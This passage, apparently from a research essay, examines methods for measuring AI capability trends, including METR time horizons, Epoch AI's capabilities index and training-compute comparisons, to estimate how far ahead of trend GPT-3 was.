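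Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks in which the model had to pick up an unusual pattern from four examples in the prompt, an ability close to the one GPT-3 became known for. On five of the tasks, success rates grew faster with model size than the formula allows, which they call accelerated emergence. A forecast from small models would have been too low. On the other three, the smallest models sometimes failed all 100,000 tries. The evidence is thin, with 20 questions per task, but it suggests that some improvements would still be surprising even if researchers measured very low success rates.

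This acceleration also counts against the popular explanation that errors accumulate over the steps of a task. Such errors can make a score rise abruptly from zero on an ordinary chart, but they can't make it grow faster than the formula predicts. If every step follows the formula, the easy steps improve first and the hardest ones then hold the score back, so growth should be slower than predicted. Hu and colleagues suggest instead that a model contains more than one mechanism for a task and that a better one takes over as the model grows. A formula based on this idea fits their data, but they consider their test of it superficial.

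PassUntil could help calculate years of progress by measuring success rates that ordinary tests score as zero. Suppose one model succeeds once in 50,000 tries, its successor a year later once in 5,000, and the next, after another year, once in 500. An ordinary 50-question test would probably give all three a score of zero, while repeated sampling would show a tenfold improvement each year. The calculation still requires choosing the shape of the trend, because the third model is exactly on time if the trend is exponential but nine years early if it is linear.

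The method doesn't work on multiple-choice tests, where guessing succeeds too often. Lucky guesses can also be a problem on other tests, because almost any short answer will turn up in 100,000 tries. Hu and colleagues removed films with titles such as "It" from their test for this reason. A success rate of one in 50,000 is evidence of ability only if it is clearly higher than luck would produce.

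### Model size, calendar time and usefulness

Most of the jumps in this dispute are measured against model size or training compute rather than time. Going from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters would take a little over a year if the largest models grew tenfold each year, and almost four years if they doubled each year.

A score that rises sharply with model size can therefore improve slowly over calendar time. Gradual improvement with size can also arrive suddenly if a developer skips the sizes in between, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.

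The size at which an ability appears also changes as training methods improve. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which GPT-3 and a 137-billion-parameter version of LaMDA scored near chance, while a later Google model, PaLM, scored above chance with only 62 billion parameters. Du and colleagues note that LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3 on MMLU with less training compute. A chart that plots one model family's scores against size doesn't include any of these improvements.

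A usable ability can improve suddenly even when the hidden quantity behind it improves smoothly. A model that gets each token right 80% of the time will get two-thirds of its five-token sums wrong, which is too many for bookkeeping. At 99% per token, it gets 95% of them right. Hu and colleagues reject the metric explanation partly because a smooth substitute doesn't explain why exact-match scores, which people care about, rise so suddenly. Exact match is the natural choice for sums, where one wrong digit spoils the answer, but a translation with one wrong word may still be useful.

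## Building the missing trend by testing older models afterwards

A finer metric is useful for older models only if someone tests them with it. Schick and Schütze tested ALBERT, and that one retest was enough to show that a model older than GPT-3 could match one of GPT-3's scores. Calculating years of progress, however, requires a series of models from different years, all tested on comparable tasks. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, built such a series in 2025. Its chart starts with GPT-2, which was released in 2019, although METR tested it years later.

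A single fixed test can't easily cover such a long period. GPT-2 would score zero on tasks that challenge the models of 2025, and newer models would all score close to 100% on tasks that GPT-2 can sometimes do. METR therefore used tasks of very different difficulty and rated each one by the time a skilled person needs to complete it.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, measured it as follows:

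1. People with relevant skills attempt each task against the clock. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times. For 21 tasks without usable times, the researchers estimated the length.
2. Each model attempts each task about eight times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure.
3. For each model, the researchers fit a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of task length.
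4. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the formula

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

where t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the bracket is zero and the chance is 50%.

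Kwa and colleagues also calculated the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time, which was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If the factor is five, β is about 0.86 with natural logarithms. A model with a horizon of one hour would then complete 80% of 12-minute tasks, 20% of five-hour tasks and 12% of ten-hour tasks.

The horizon describes how difficult tasks are, not how long a model works on them. It is also an average over tasks that vary a lot. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 has a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

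### Sixty-six short tasks for the old models

Kwa and colleagues at METR first estimated a trend using only nine models from 2023 and 2024 and two existing sets of tasks. They took 97 tasks from HCAST, which covers software work that takes people between one minute and 30 hours. The other set, RE-Bench, has seven machine learning research tasks of eight hours each. Time horizons seemed to double about every six months, but the error bars were very wide because only two of the models came from 2023. With the 2024 models alone, the doubling time was about three months.

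To get a longer record, METR wrote 66 tasks that take people between one and 30 seconds. In one, the model has to pick which of four files is most likely to contain a password, and one of the files is called "credentials.txt". In others, it decides which team should look into an alert, fills in a word of code or does simple arithmetic. METR calls the set SWAA, for software atomic actions.

Kwa and colleagues ran GPT-2 on only these 66 tasks. It can't take in enough text to work with the software METR uses to give models tools, so they filled in a score of zero for all 104 longer tasks. OpenAI no longer offered the original GPT-3, so METR tested davinci-002, which OpenAI describes as equivalent, and plotted the result at GPT-3's release date. METR used a substitute for GPT-3.5 in the same way.

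| Model | 66 short tasks (% success) | HCAST (% success) | RE-Bench (% success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 40 | Filled in as 0 | Filled in as 0 |
| davinci-002, for GPT-3 | 65 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, for GPT-3.5 | 95 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4 (first version) | 98 | 23 | 0 |
| o1 | 100 | 54 | 7 |

The zeros for GPT-3's replacement were measured. Kwa and colleagues use them to justify filling in zeros for GPT-2, which is a much weaker model. They report that removing the filled-in zeros has a negligible effect on their results. This is plausible, since a model that fails most tasks lasting a few seconds will almost certainly fail tasks lasting an hour, and recording those failures adds little information.

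The short tasks, by contrast, are essential. Without them, GPT-2 and the model used in place of GPT-3 would score zero on every task, and METR could say only that their time horizons were well below the length of most HCAST tasks.

### The trend with and without the old models

GPT-2 has a time horizon of about two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, has one of about 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon and found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. An exponential trend fits these points much better than a linear or hyperbolic one.

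Leaving out the short tasks and every model from before 2023 gives a doubling time of 172 days. The difference from the estimate that includes them is within the margin of error, so the older results are consistent with the recent trend and don't establish that it has sped up. Including the older models makes the trend less dependent on a few models released close together.

METR (2026) later expanded the suite to 228 tasks and remeasured 14 models. It did not remeasure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, because its new software for giving models tools would have needed significant changes to run them. Instead, METR combined these three models' old estimates with the new ones. The doubling time for the long trend was 196 days on both the old data and the combined data, but the estimate for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

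The joined series no longer uses the same tasks for every model. This probably matters little for the oldest models. All 73 added tasks come from HCAST, where GPT-3's replacement had scored zero, so GPT-2 and GPT-3 would mostly have scored zero on them too. It matters more for GPT-4. The estimated horizon fell by 35% for its first version, from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, and by 57% for a November 2023 version, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes.

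*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that public models are progressing fast in skills relevant to AI research, but that these skills are getting harder to measure. METR had already warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its suite of tasks.

### Years of progress on the time horizon scale

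On an exponential trend, the calculation is

progress = log₂(new horizon ÷ old horizon) × doubling time

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about 60 minutes, and o3 had one of about 110 minutes. The ratio is 1.83, or 0.87 doublings, which equals 6.1 months of progress at a doubling time of seven months. The two releases were about 1.7 months apart, so the discontinuity is 4.4 months.

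METR's later estimates for the same two models give somewhat different results:

| Estimates used | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (minutes) | o3 (minutes) | Progress (months) | Discontinuity (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 60 | 110 | 6.1 | 4.4 |
| First suite, as listed in January 2026 | 56 | 94 | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| Expanded suite | 60 | 121 | 7.1 | 5.4 |

The confidence intervals for the individual horizons are much wider than this. On the expanded suite, METR gives 32 to 106 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 74 to 201 minutes for o3. But if the tasks of a given length are unusually hard, all the models' measured horizons fall together, so the ratio between two models is more certain than either horizon.

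The choice of past rate matters as much as the choice of estimates. The same gain would equal only 3.8 months of progress at the 131-day doubling time that METR found for models released since 2023. But that rate wouldn't be a fair baseline for o3, because METR calculated it partly from o3 and later models.

The time horizon has no built-in maximum, unlike the percentage scores on ImageNet and LAMBADA, so a discontinuity of ten years is conceivable, though it would be extreme. Ten years at a seven-month doubling time is about 17 doublings. If the previous model had a horizon of one hour, the next would need a horizon of roughly 145,000 hours, or more than 70 years of full-time work.

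The new series doesn't yet show whether GPT-3 broke a trend, because GPT-2 is the oldest model on the chart and so GPT-3 has only one earlier point. METR would have to add a model from before GPT-2, such as the first GPT model of 2018, and that model would have to score above chance on the short tasks. GPT-3.5, the third point, is the first model that can be compared with the retrospective trend.

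GPT-3.5 is an awkward starting point because the horizon of its replacement is hard to measure. The replacement completed 95% of the tasks of up to 30 seconds and 1% of those in HCAST, most of which take longer than four minutes. METR had very few tasks between these lengths, where the horizon falls, so the 50% point depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the gap limits how well they can measure horizons in this range.

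### Joining benchmarks through shared models

Building a long series takes less work with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, because it uses existing benchmark scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models have scores on both of their benchmarks.

The method gives each model m an ability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D, both on the same scale. The predicted score is

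score of m on b = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is the same function as in METR's formula and α is a slope, which depends on how widely the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of the benchmark scores 50%. A computer program searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores.

Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark and a new model scores 88% on a hard one. A third model scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 50% on the hard one. To keep the sums simple, both slopes are 1 and the easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0.

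- The old model scored 50% on the easy benchmark, so its ability is 0.
- The third model scored 88% there, so its ability is about 2, because σ(2) = 0.88.
- It scored 50% on the hard benchmark, which must therefore have a difficulty of 2.
- The new model scored 88% on the hard benchmark, so its ability is about 4.

The new model is four units above the old one, although they have no test in common. With real data the slopes are also unknown, and estimating them requires more overlap. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and excluded models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

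The units are arbitrary, and Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense test about what pronouns refer to. On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, and Ho and colleagues built no assumption about dates into the fit.

### What a zero adds to the index

A model that scores 100% on one benchmark and 0% on another can't link the two, because its scores show that the second is harder but not by how much. Ho and colleagues mention that GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, even though GPT-2 was much more capable.

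The formula shows why. Take an invented benchmark with 300 questions, a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 2:

| Ability of the model | Predicted score (%) | Expected correct answers out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.0 | 3 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.7 |
| −1 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| −3 | 0.0006 | 0.002 |

By the rule of three, a model that fails all 300 questions probably has a true success rate below 1%. Its ability is therefore probably below

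D + (1 ÷ α) × ln(0.01 ÷ 0.99) = 3 − 2.3 = 0.7

There is no corresponding lower limit. An ability of −1 fits the zero about as well as an ability of −3, and lower values always fit slightly better. If a model scored only zeros, its estimated ability would therefore fall indefinitely without some constraint. Ho and colleagues' program prevents this by penalizing extreme values, but the estimate would then depend on the penalty rather than on the model's performance.

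Zeros cause a related problem for the newest benchmarks. Few models do well on these benchmarks at first, so most scores lie on the flat part of the curve. Ho and colleagues think that the index somewhat overestimates the benchmarks' difficulty as a result. The error should shrink once better models have been tested.

An old model needs at least one test on which its score was neither perfect nor hopeless. GPT-3 has several among the 38 benchmarks, including LAMBADA, HellaSwag, PIQA, TriviaQA and SuperGLUE, which were all in the GPT-3 paper.

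### Years of progress on the index

Ho and colleagues searched their series for a change of pace and found that the yearly gain in ability rose from 0.352 units to 0.689 around April 2024. The 0.352 figure can serve as the past rate for OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to write out its reasoning before answering. It came out in September 2024 with an ability of 2.16. The best earlier model among the paper's examples is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released that June, with 1.81.

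progress = (2.16 − 1.81) ÷ 0.352 = 1.0 years

About three months had passed, so the discontinuity is roughly nine months. This calculation works even if no single benchmark covers the whole period.

The change of pace is less certain than the figures suggest. When Ho and colleagues ran their search on simulated data in which progress never sped up, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations, not to confirm them. In this case, METR's data provide some support, since Kwa and colleagues also saw signs of faster growth from 2024 in them.

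The two scales generally agree fairly well. A simple formula that converts ability on the index into a time horizon accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizons. By that formula, 0.55 units a year corresponds to a doubling time of about four months.

### Tasks chosen in hindsight

Anyone who writes a test for old models already knows roughly what they could do, which could bias the test. METR took some precautions. The people who wrote the short tasks did so without seeing any model's results, and developed the prompt on a separate set of tasks. They wrote 71 tasks and used human results to decide which to keep, dropping five that more than one person had failed. The longer tasks also avoid the selection effect seen in Humanity's Last Exam, because the people who made them were not looking for questions that current models fail.

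Hindsight still influenced the format of the tasks. Kwa and colleagues aimed for tasks of 2 to 15 seconds so they could measure GPT-2 and GPT-3, and wrote them as multiple-choice or fill-in-the-blank questions, which a program that continues text can answer. A person also needs only a few seconds to close a window on a screen or rename a file, but GPT-2 could have done neither without tools. If the short tasks had been of that kind, its horizon would have been too low to measure. The two-second figure fairly describes GPT-2 on brief text questions about software, but not on two-second tasks in general.

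Guessing raises the scores of the oldest models too. Some of the short tasks have four options, so random guessing gets about a quarter of them right, and METR's formula doesn't correct for this. If all the tasks had four options, GPT-2 could score 40% by solving only 20% of them and guessing on the rest. Kwa and colleagues note that guessing affects only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3 and does not meaningfully change the study's results.

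A rough check supports them. The time horizon grew from two seconds in February 2019 to 110 minutes in April 2025, which is 11.7 doublings in 74 months, or one every 6.3 months. If GPT-2's true horizon were half a second, the doubling time would be 5.4 months, and if it were eight seconds, 7.6 months. A fourfold error in the oldest point changes the doubling time by only about a month because the record is so long.

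METR also timed people differently on the short tasks and the longer ones. On the short tasks, its own employees used a program that started the clock only after they had read the general instructions. On the longer ones, outside contractors worked in the same environment as the models. When these tasks took 5 to 15 minutes, the contractors spent a quarter to three-quarters of that time reading instructions and working out how to submit an answer. A task that METR lists at ten minutes may therefore involve only a few minutes of actual work.

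Errors in the human times have little effect on estimated years of progress if they change every task's time by the same factor, because those estimates depend on the ratio between two horizons and the factor cancels out. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that affects only short tasks, or only long ones, does not cancel. For example, ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people.

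### Equal steps on the scale

A years-of-progress calculation extends the past rate beyond the last value, so it assumes that each doubling is an equally large step. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption with METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. They estimated from the data how hard tasks of each length are for AI, instead of assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take.

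Difficulty for models turned out to barely increase as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes, so a model that can do two-minute tasks may need only a small improvement to do 30-minute ones. Outside that range, difficulty rises roughly as METR had assumed. This version of the difficulty estimates also predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's did.

A rise in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes and a rise from 30 minutes to five hours are both tenfold, so at a seven-month doubling time each equals 23 months of progress. But Nguyen and Fithian estimate that the first is much easier. A model that crossed the flat range in one release would seem to have made a big jump when it had not. Comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with o3 is safer, since both horizons are above 30 minutes.

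*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues more broadly that AI capability has no scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree does for temperature, because every measure is only related to capability. Judging whether a model was a big leap requires such a scale. This is a good reason not to treat years of progress as a measure of how much better a model is, but the calculation can still show whether a particular quantity, such as the time horizon, rose ahead of its own trend.

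### Old models with unsuitable tools

The old models' scores on longer tasks partly reflect the software that METR ran them with. This software lets a model issue commands on a computer, but the model has to write each command in a fixed format. The model tested in place of GPT-3 often got the format wrong, even after a reminder that spelled it out. Its score of zero on HCAST therefore reflects both not knowing how to do the tasks and not being able to operate the tools.

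Nobody tried very hard to separate them. Kwa and colleagues spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time adapting the set-up to o1, and the same amount of time adapting it to the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but made at most minor changes for the other models. They describe their results as a reasonable lower bound, and as with ALBERT, better elicitation might bring out more ability.

Even small changes to the set-up can affect the results. On the same tasks, METR measured a time horizon for GPT-4o of 9.2 minutes with its old software and 6.0 minutes with its new software. At a seven-month doubling time, that difference equals more than four months of progress, about the size of o3's whole discontinuity.

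If METR underestimates old models, the past trend looks steeper than it was, and a later jump equals fewer years of progress at that rate. Using davinci-002 in place of the original GPT-3 could have the opposite effect. If davinci-002 is better, the chart overstates ability in 2020 and makes later progress look too slow. METR can't check because retrospective testing requires access to the old model, and the original GPT-3 is no longer available.

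### One number for many abilities

METR and Epoch AI each summarize a model's ability as a single number, which depends on the tasks used. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, an analysis of a different set of machine learning tasks, gives GPT-4 a horizon of 24 minutes, several times METR's figure. It gives GPT-5 a horizon of 14.5 hours, compared with about three and a half hours on METR's expanded suite. Its doubling time of 4.8 months is close to METR's 131 days for recent models. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

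A single number can also hide uneven progress. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Separately, Epoch AI found that progress had recently accelerated on three measures that focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on the results. It cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

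The index can show whether GPT-3 was ahead of its time in general, but not whether its few-shot learning was. When a model had several scores on a benchmark from different set-ups, Ho and colleagues used the highest. One model's place on the index may therefore be based on results with worked examples in the prompt, and another's on results without them.

METR's 66 short tasks come closer, because METR included worked examples in the prompt. GPT-2 scored 40%, GPT-3's replacement 65% and GPT-3.5's replacement 95%. If these scores are dated to the original models' releases, in February 2019, May 2020 and March 2022, they form a small few-shot record with two scores before GPT-3.5. Between those two, the score rose by 20 percentage points a year. At that rate, the next 30-point gain would have taken 1.5 years. It took about 1.8 years, which puts GPT-3.5 about four months behind the trend.

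However, the scores are close to their maximum, and the last few points are probably harder to gain than those in the middle. A common adjustment is to convert each score to the logarithm of its odds, ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. With this adjustment, the same three scores put GPT-3.5 about a year ahead.

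## Estimating from bounds, prediction error and training compute

Retesting works only for models that somebody can still run. A researcher without the old models can use a stand-in trend, which is a trend in another quantity that was recorded. For few-shot learning, the stand-in could be a related series of scores that puts a bound on how fast the ability was improving, the models' error in predicting text, or the compute used to train them. None of these measures few-shot learning directly, so each estimate depends on an assumption about how the stand-in relates to few-shot learning.

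### The Great Eastern and the Royal Navy

At its launch in 1858, the Great Eastern was about six times larger by volume than any other ship afloat. AI Impacts had no full record of the world's largest ships to compare it with, so its *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) uses the record of the Royal Navy's largest warships instead.

As AI Impacts explains in its methodology, the warship sizes limit how fast the missing trend could have risen. The world's largest ship was always at least as large as the navy's largest, and by the 1850s the two were nearly the same size, so the world record can't have grown much faster than the navy's. If it grew more slowly, the Great Eastern's lead would equal even more years of growth, so the navy's rate gives a minimum for the discontinuity.

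The tonnage figures come from an old formula that estimates cargo capacity from a ship's length and width. The navy's largest ship measured 1,522 tons in 1637 and 3,853 tons in 1855, which is growth of 0.427% a year. The Great Eastern measured 22,990 tons, or 5.97 times the 1855 figure:

years of progress = ln(5.97) ÷ ln(1.00427) = about 419

discontinuity = 419 − 3 = 416 years

The same calculation with displacement, the weight of water that a ship pushes aside, gives 407 years.

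The world's largest ship in 1855 was a passenger liner, the RMS Persia, at 3,996 tons. Starting from the Persia instead lowers the discontinuity only slightly, to about 392 years. A giant ship launched between 1855 and 1858 would change the figure much more, but AI Impacts knows of none and doubts there was one.

The shape of the trend has a far larger effect. The navy's tonnages also fit a hyperbola, on which 1 ÷ tonnage³ falls in a straight line. That line reaches zero in about 1869, when the formula predicts ships of unlimited size. On this tonnage trend, a ship of any size launched in 1858 can therefore be at most about 11 years early. The Great Eastern is 11 years ahead by tonnage and 13 by displacement.

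A ship longer than the Great Eastern appeared in 1899 and one with a larger gross tonnage in 1901, so the Great Eastern was about 40 years ahead of other ships. Neither curve fits these dates. The exponential trend would have taken until 2274 to reach a ship of this size, and the hyperbola would have taken until 1869.

### An equivalent bound for a language model

A bound of this kind needs a recent value and a minimum for earlier values. Natural Questions has both, since GPT-2 was scored on it and no earlier model can have scored below 0%. The earlier example, which invented a score of zero for June 2018, can therefore be read as a bound. If scores rose linearly from that date, GPT-3 was at least 2.9 years ahead.

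On an exponential trend, a lower bound of zero on an earlier score is useless because it sets no maximum growth rate. Retesting an older model would help. If the first GPT model, from 2018, scored 1% today, even with a poor prompt, it must have been at least that good in 2018. GPT-3 would then have been at most about four months late.

Zero-shot scores are the closest counterpart to the navy's ships. A prompt that may contain up to 100 examples may also contain none, so the best score under that rule is at least the best zero-shot score. On LAMBADA, GPT-2 held the zero-shot record with 63.2%, and Turing-NLG held it a year later with 68.0%.

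But the two series also have to be about level at the most recent date, and here they almost certainly weren't. Brown and colleagues report that a GPT-3 family model with only 2.7 billion parameters scored above 68.0% with examples in the prompt. Turing-NLG had 17 billion parameters and would probably have scored much higher than 68.0% with examples, but nobody published such a test.

Suppose Turing-NLG would have scored 78% with examples. GPT-2's few-shot score was at least 63.2%, so the past rate of improvement was at most 14.8 points a year. GPT-3's 86.4% would then be a gain of 8.4 points, or at least 0.57 years of progress at the past rate. About 0.29 years had passed since Turing-NLG, so the discontinuity would be at least about three months. The estimate from zero-shot scores alone was three and a half years. One test of Turing-NLG with examples would have shown which estimate was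 closer.

### Prediction error on Penn Treebank

Penn Treebank is a collection of English text that researchers have long used to measure perplexity. It was one of the few such tests that Brown and colleagues could use for GPT-3, because it predates the modern internet. They dropped four others because the text came from Wikipedia and was in GPT-3's training data, and a fifth because much of its text was also in that data.

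GPT-3 had a perplexity of 20.5, and the best earlier zero-shot result was GPT-2's 35.8. Loss therefore fell from 5.16 to 4.36 bits per word. On a geometric average, GPT-3 gave the right word a probability about 1.75 times as high as GPT-2 did.

The zero-shot results of GPT-2 and GPT-3 alone don't show how fast scores were improving before GPT-3. In 2021, a forum commenter charted a longer record of Penn Treebank results and estimated that ordinary progress would have taken another one or two years to reach GPT-3's score. If GPT-2's result was the last point before GPT-3, this estimate implies that the loss had been falling by 0.25 to 0.36 bits a year.

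The longer record probably includes models trained on Penn Treebank's own training text, which makes its test text easier to predict. GPT-3 was not trained on that text, so its lead may have been larger in an equal comparison.

The estimate applies to few-shot learning only if models with the same perplexity, old or new, are also about equally good at learning from a prompt. The relationship can be nonlinear. For example, few-shot scores could stay near zero until perplexity fell to 25 and then rise sharply, and a model that reached a given perplexity two years early would still have reached the matching few-shot score two years early.

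Some evidence supports such a relationship. Within the GPT-3 family, few-shot scores generally rose as the loss fell. Du and colleagues found that models with equal loss did about equally well on benchmarks regardless of size, although they trained all the models on the same mixture of text.

The relationship is less likely to hold when the record mixes different kinds of model. A small model trained on Penn Treebank may predict that dataset's text well but be unable to translate a sentence from examples. Olsson and colleagues' in-context learning score is another reason for doubt, because it hardly changed with model size even though larger models had lower loss. Some researchers reject perplexity altogether as a measure of what matters about a model.

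### Converting GPT-3's training compute into years

Training compute has the most complete record of the three, because anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of text it trained on can estimate it. Brown and colleagues estimated it for their own models and several earlier ones. They counted six operations per parameter for each training token. For T5-11B, a Google model from October 2019, they counted three, because it uses only half of its parameters for any one token.

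| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (billions) | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-11B | 11 | 1,000 | 3.30 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 13B | 13 | 300 | 2.31 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 | 175 | 300 | 3.14 × 10²³ |

GPT-3 used 9.5 times as much compute as T5-11B and came out about 0.6 years later. Calculating a discontinuity from these figures also requires a past growth rate.

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reports that the compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown 11.5-fold a year. At that rate, GPT-3's gain equals log₂(9.5) × 3.4 months of growth, or 11 months (0.9 years). Subtracting the 0.6 years that had passed leaves a lead of 0.3 years.

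Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* gives a slower growth rate of four- to five-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024. At 4.5-fold a year, the gain corresponds to ln(9.5) ÷ ln(4.5) = 1.5 years of growth, and the lead is 0.9 years.

Epoch AI's headline rate includes GPT-3 and many later models, which nobody could have known about in 2020. Its analysis also gives rates from models released up to June 2020, and these put GPT-3 either less or further ahead:

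| Past growth rate | Growth per year | Years of progress | GPT-3's lead in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, largest runs from 2012 | 11.5-fold | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Epoch AI, language models, 2017–2024 | 9.5-fold | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Epoch AI, ten largest models at each date, 2010–2020 | 6.9-fold | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Epoch AI, headline rate, 2010–2024 | 4.5-fold | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Epoch AI, notable models, 2010–2020 | 3.2-fold | 1.9 | 1.3 |

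The rate OpenAI measured was out of date by 2020. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, note that one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much compute as the 2012 model that popularised deep learning, which is growth of about 5.7-fold a year. They argue that OpenAI's rate could not last.

### Which earlier models to count

The lead also depends on which model held the record before GPT-3. An estimate posted on a forum puts Meena, a chatbot that Google described in January 2020, at about 1.8 × 10²³ operations, more than half of GPT-3's total. The estimate is rougher than the figures for T5-11B because it relies on how long Google's chips ran and a guess at their efficiency. If the estimate is right, GPT-3's gain over the previous record was equal to only three to five months of growth at the usual rate, which is no lead, since four months had passed.

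GPT-3 is behind the trend in training compute when every kind of AI system is counted. According to AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*, OpenAI's chart covers selected well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time. The chart ends with AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go. *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* estimates that by 2021 a model would have needed roughly 100 times GPT-3's compute to stay on OpenAI's line. A hundredfold increase takes about 23 months at that rate. GPT-3 was about a year old in 2021, so it was roughly a year behind the line when it came out.

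For few-shot learning, other language models are the better comparison, because a program trained to play Go can't translate, however much compute is used to train it. Epoch AI found that the training compute of language models started low and caught up with that of the largest AI systems around mid-2020, close to GPT-3's release. It then grew more slowly, at about five-fold a year. Some of GPT-3's lead over T5-11B may therefore reflect developers moving money to language models from other kinds of AI.

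Better training methods also complicate the estimate, because they let developers get more ability from the same compute. Epoch AI attributes about two-thirds of the past decade's improvement in language models to scale. If compute growth of 4.5-fold a year produced that two-thirds, total progress was 1.5 times as fast as compute growth alone would have made it. GPT-3's lead would then fall from 0.9 to 0.4 years, assuming its methods were no better than T5-11B's.

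### What a developer could have built in 2019

A developer with Google's resources could probably have trained something very similar to the GPT-3 paper's 13-billion-parameter model in late 2019. The model took about 70% of the compute that Google had spent on T5-11B. Brown and colleagues used almost the same design as GPT-2, and the web pages in their main source of training text dated from 2016 to 2019.

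Such a model would already have been good at learning from examples. On TriviaQA, where neither model could look anything up, the 13-billion-parameter model answered 57.5% of questions correctly with examples in the prompt, while T5-11B scored 50.1% after fine-tuning. On WebQuestions, another set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 33.5%, below T5-11B's 37.4%.

The next table adds the 6.7-billion-parameter model so that the last two steps in size can be compared. The final two columns show how many points each doubling of training compute added. SuperGLUE scores are for the development questions, so GPT-3 has 73.2 here rather than 71.8.

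| Few-shot test | 6.7B | 13B | 175B | Points per doubling, 6.7B to 13B | Points per doubling, 13B to 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 63.6 | 66.9 | 73.2 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| TriviaQA | 51.6 | 57.5 | 71.2 | 6.2 | 3.6 |
| WebQuestions | 27.7 | 33.5 | 41.5 | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| SAT analogies | 51.9 | 53.5 | 65.2 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| Remove inserted characters | 11.0 | 27.3 | 67.2 | 17.2 | 10.6 |

On four of these five tests, the step to GPT-3 added fewer points per doubling than the step before. GPT-3's large gains on those four came from a large increase in compute, and there is no sign that few-shot learning suddenly began to improve faster than compute would suggest. The SAT analogies are an exception, but that test has only 374 questions, so a difference of a point or two between the smaller models could be chance. Arithmetic is a clearer exception, since the 13-billion-parameter model failed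 most of the problem types that GPT-3 could partly solve.

The comparison shows only what was possible in 2019. Google built T5-11B for fine-tuning, and no developer released a model like the 13-billion-parameter one that year. A record of actual few-shot scores would still have had no entries between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

### Where the estimates agree

GPT-3 was an estimated one to two years ahead of other language models based on perplexity, and zero to 1.3 years ahead based on training compute. The bound from Natural Questions is compatible with both estimates if few-shot scores were growing exponentially. If they were growing linearly, GPT-3 was at least 2.9 years ahead on that test, which is inconsistent with both estimates.

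The agreement between the perplexity and compute estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two methods largely measure the same lead. Brown and colleagues found that loss fell along a smooth curve as compute grew, with at most a slight departure at the largest sizes, so a model trained with unusually high compute for its date will also have an unusually low loss.

A lead of under two years suggests that other developers would have matched GPT-3's compute and perplexity by about 2022 if OpenAI had never trained it. If few-shot ability depends on those two quantities, it would also have appeared by then.

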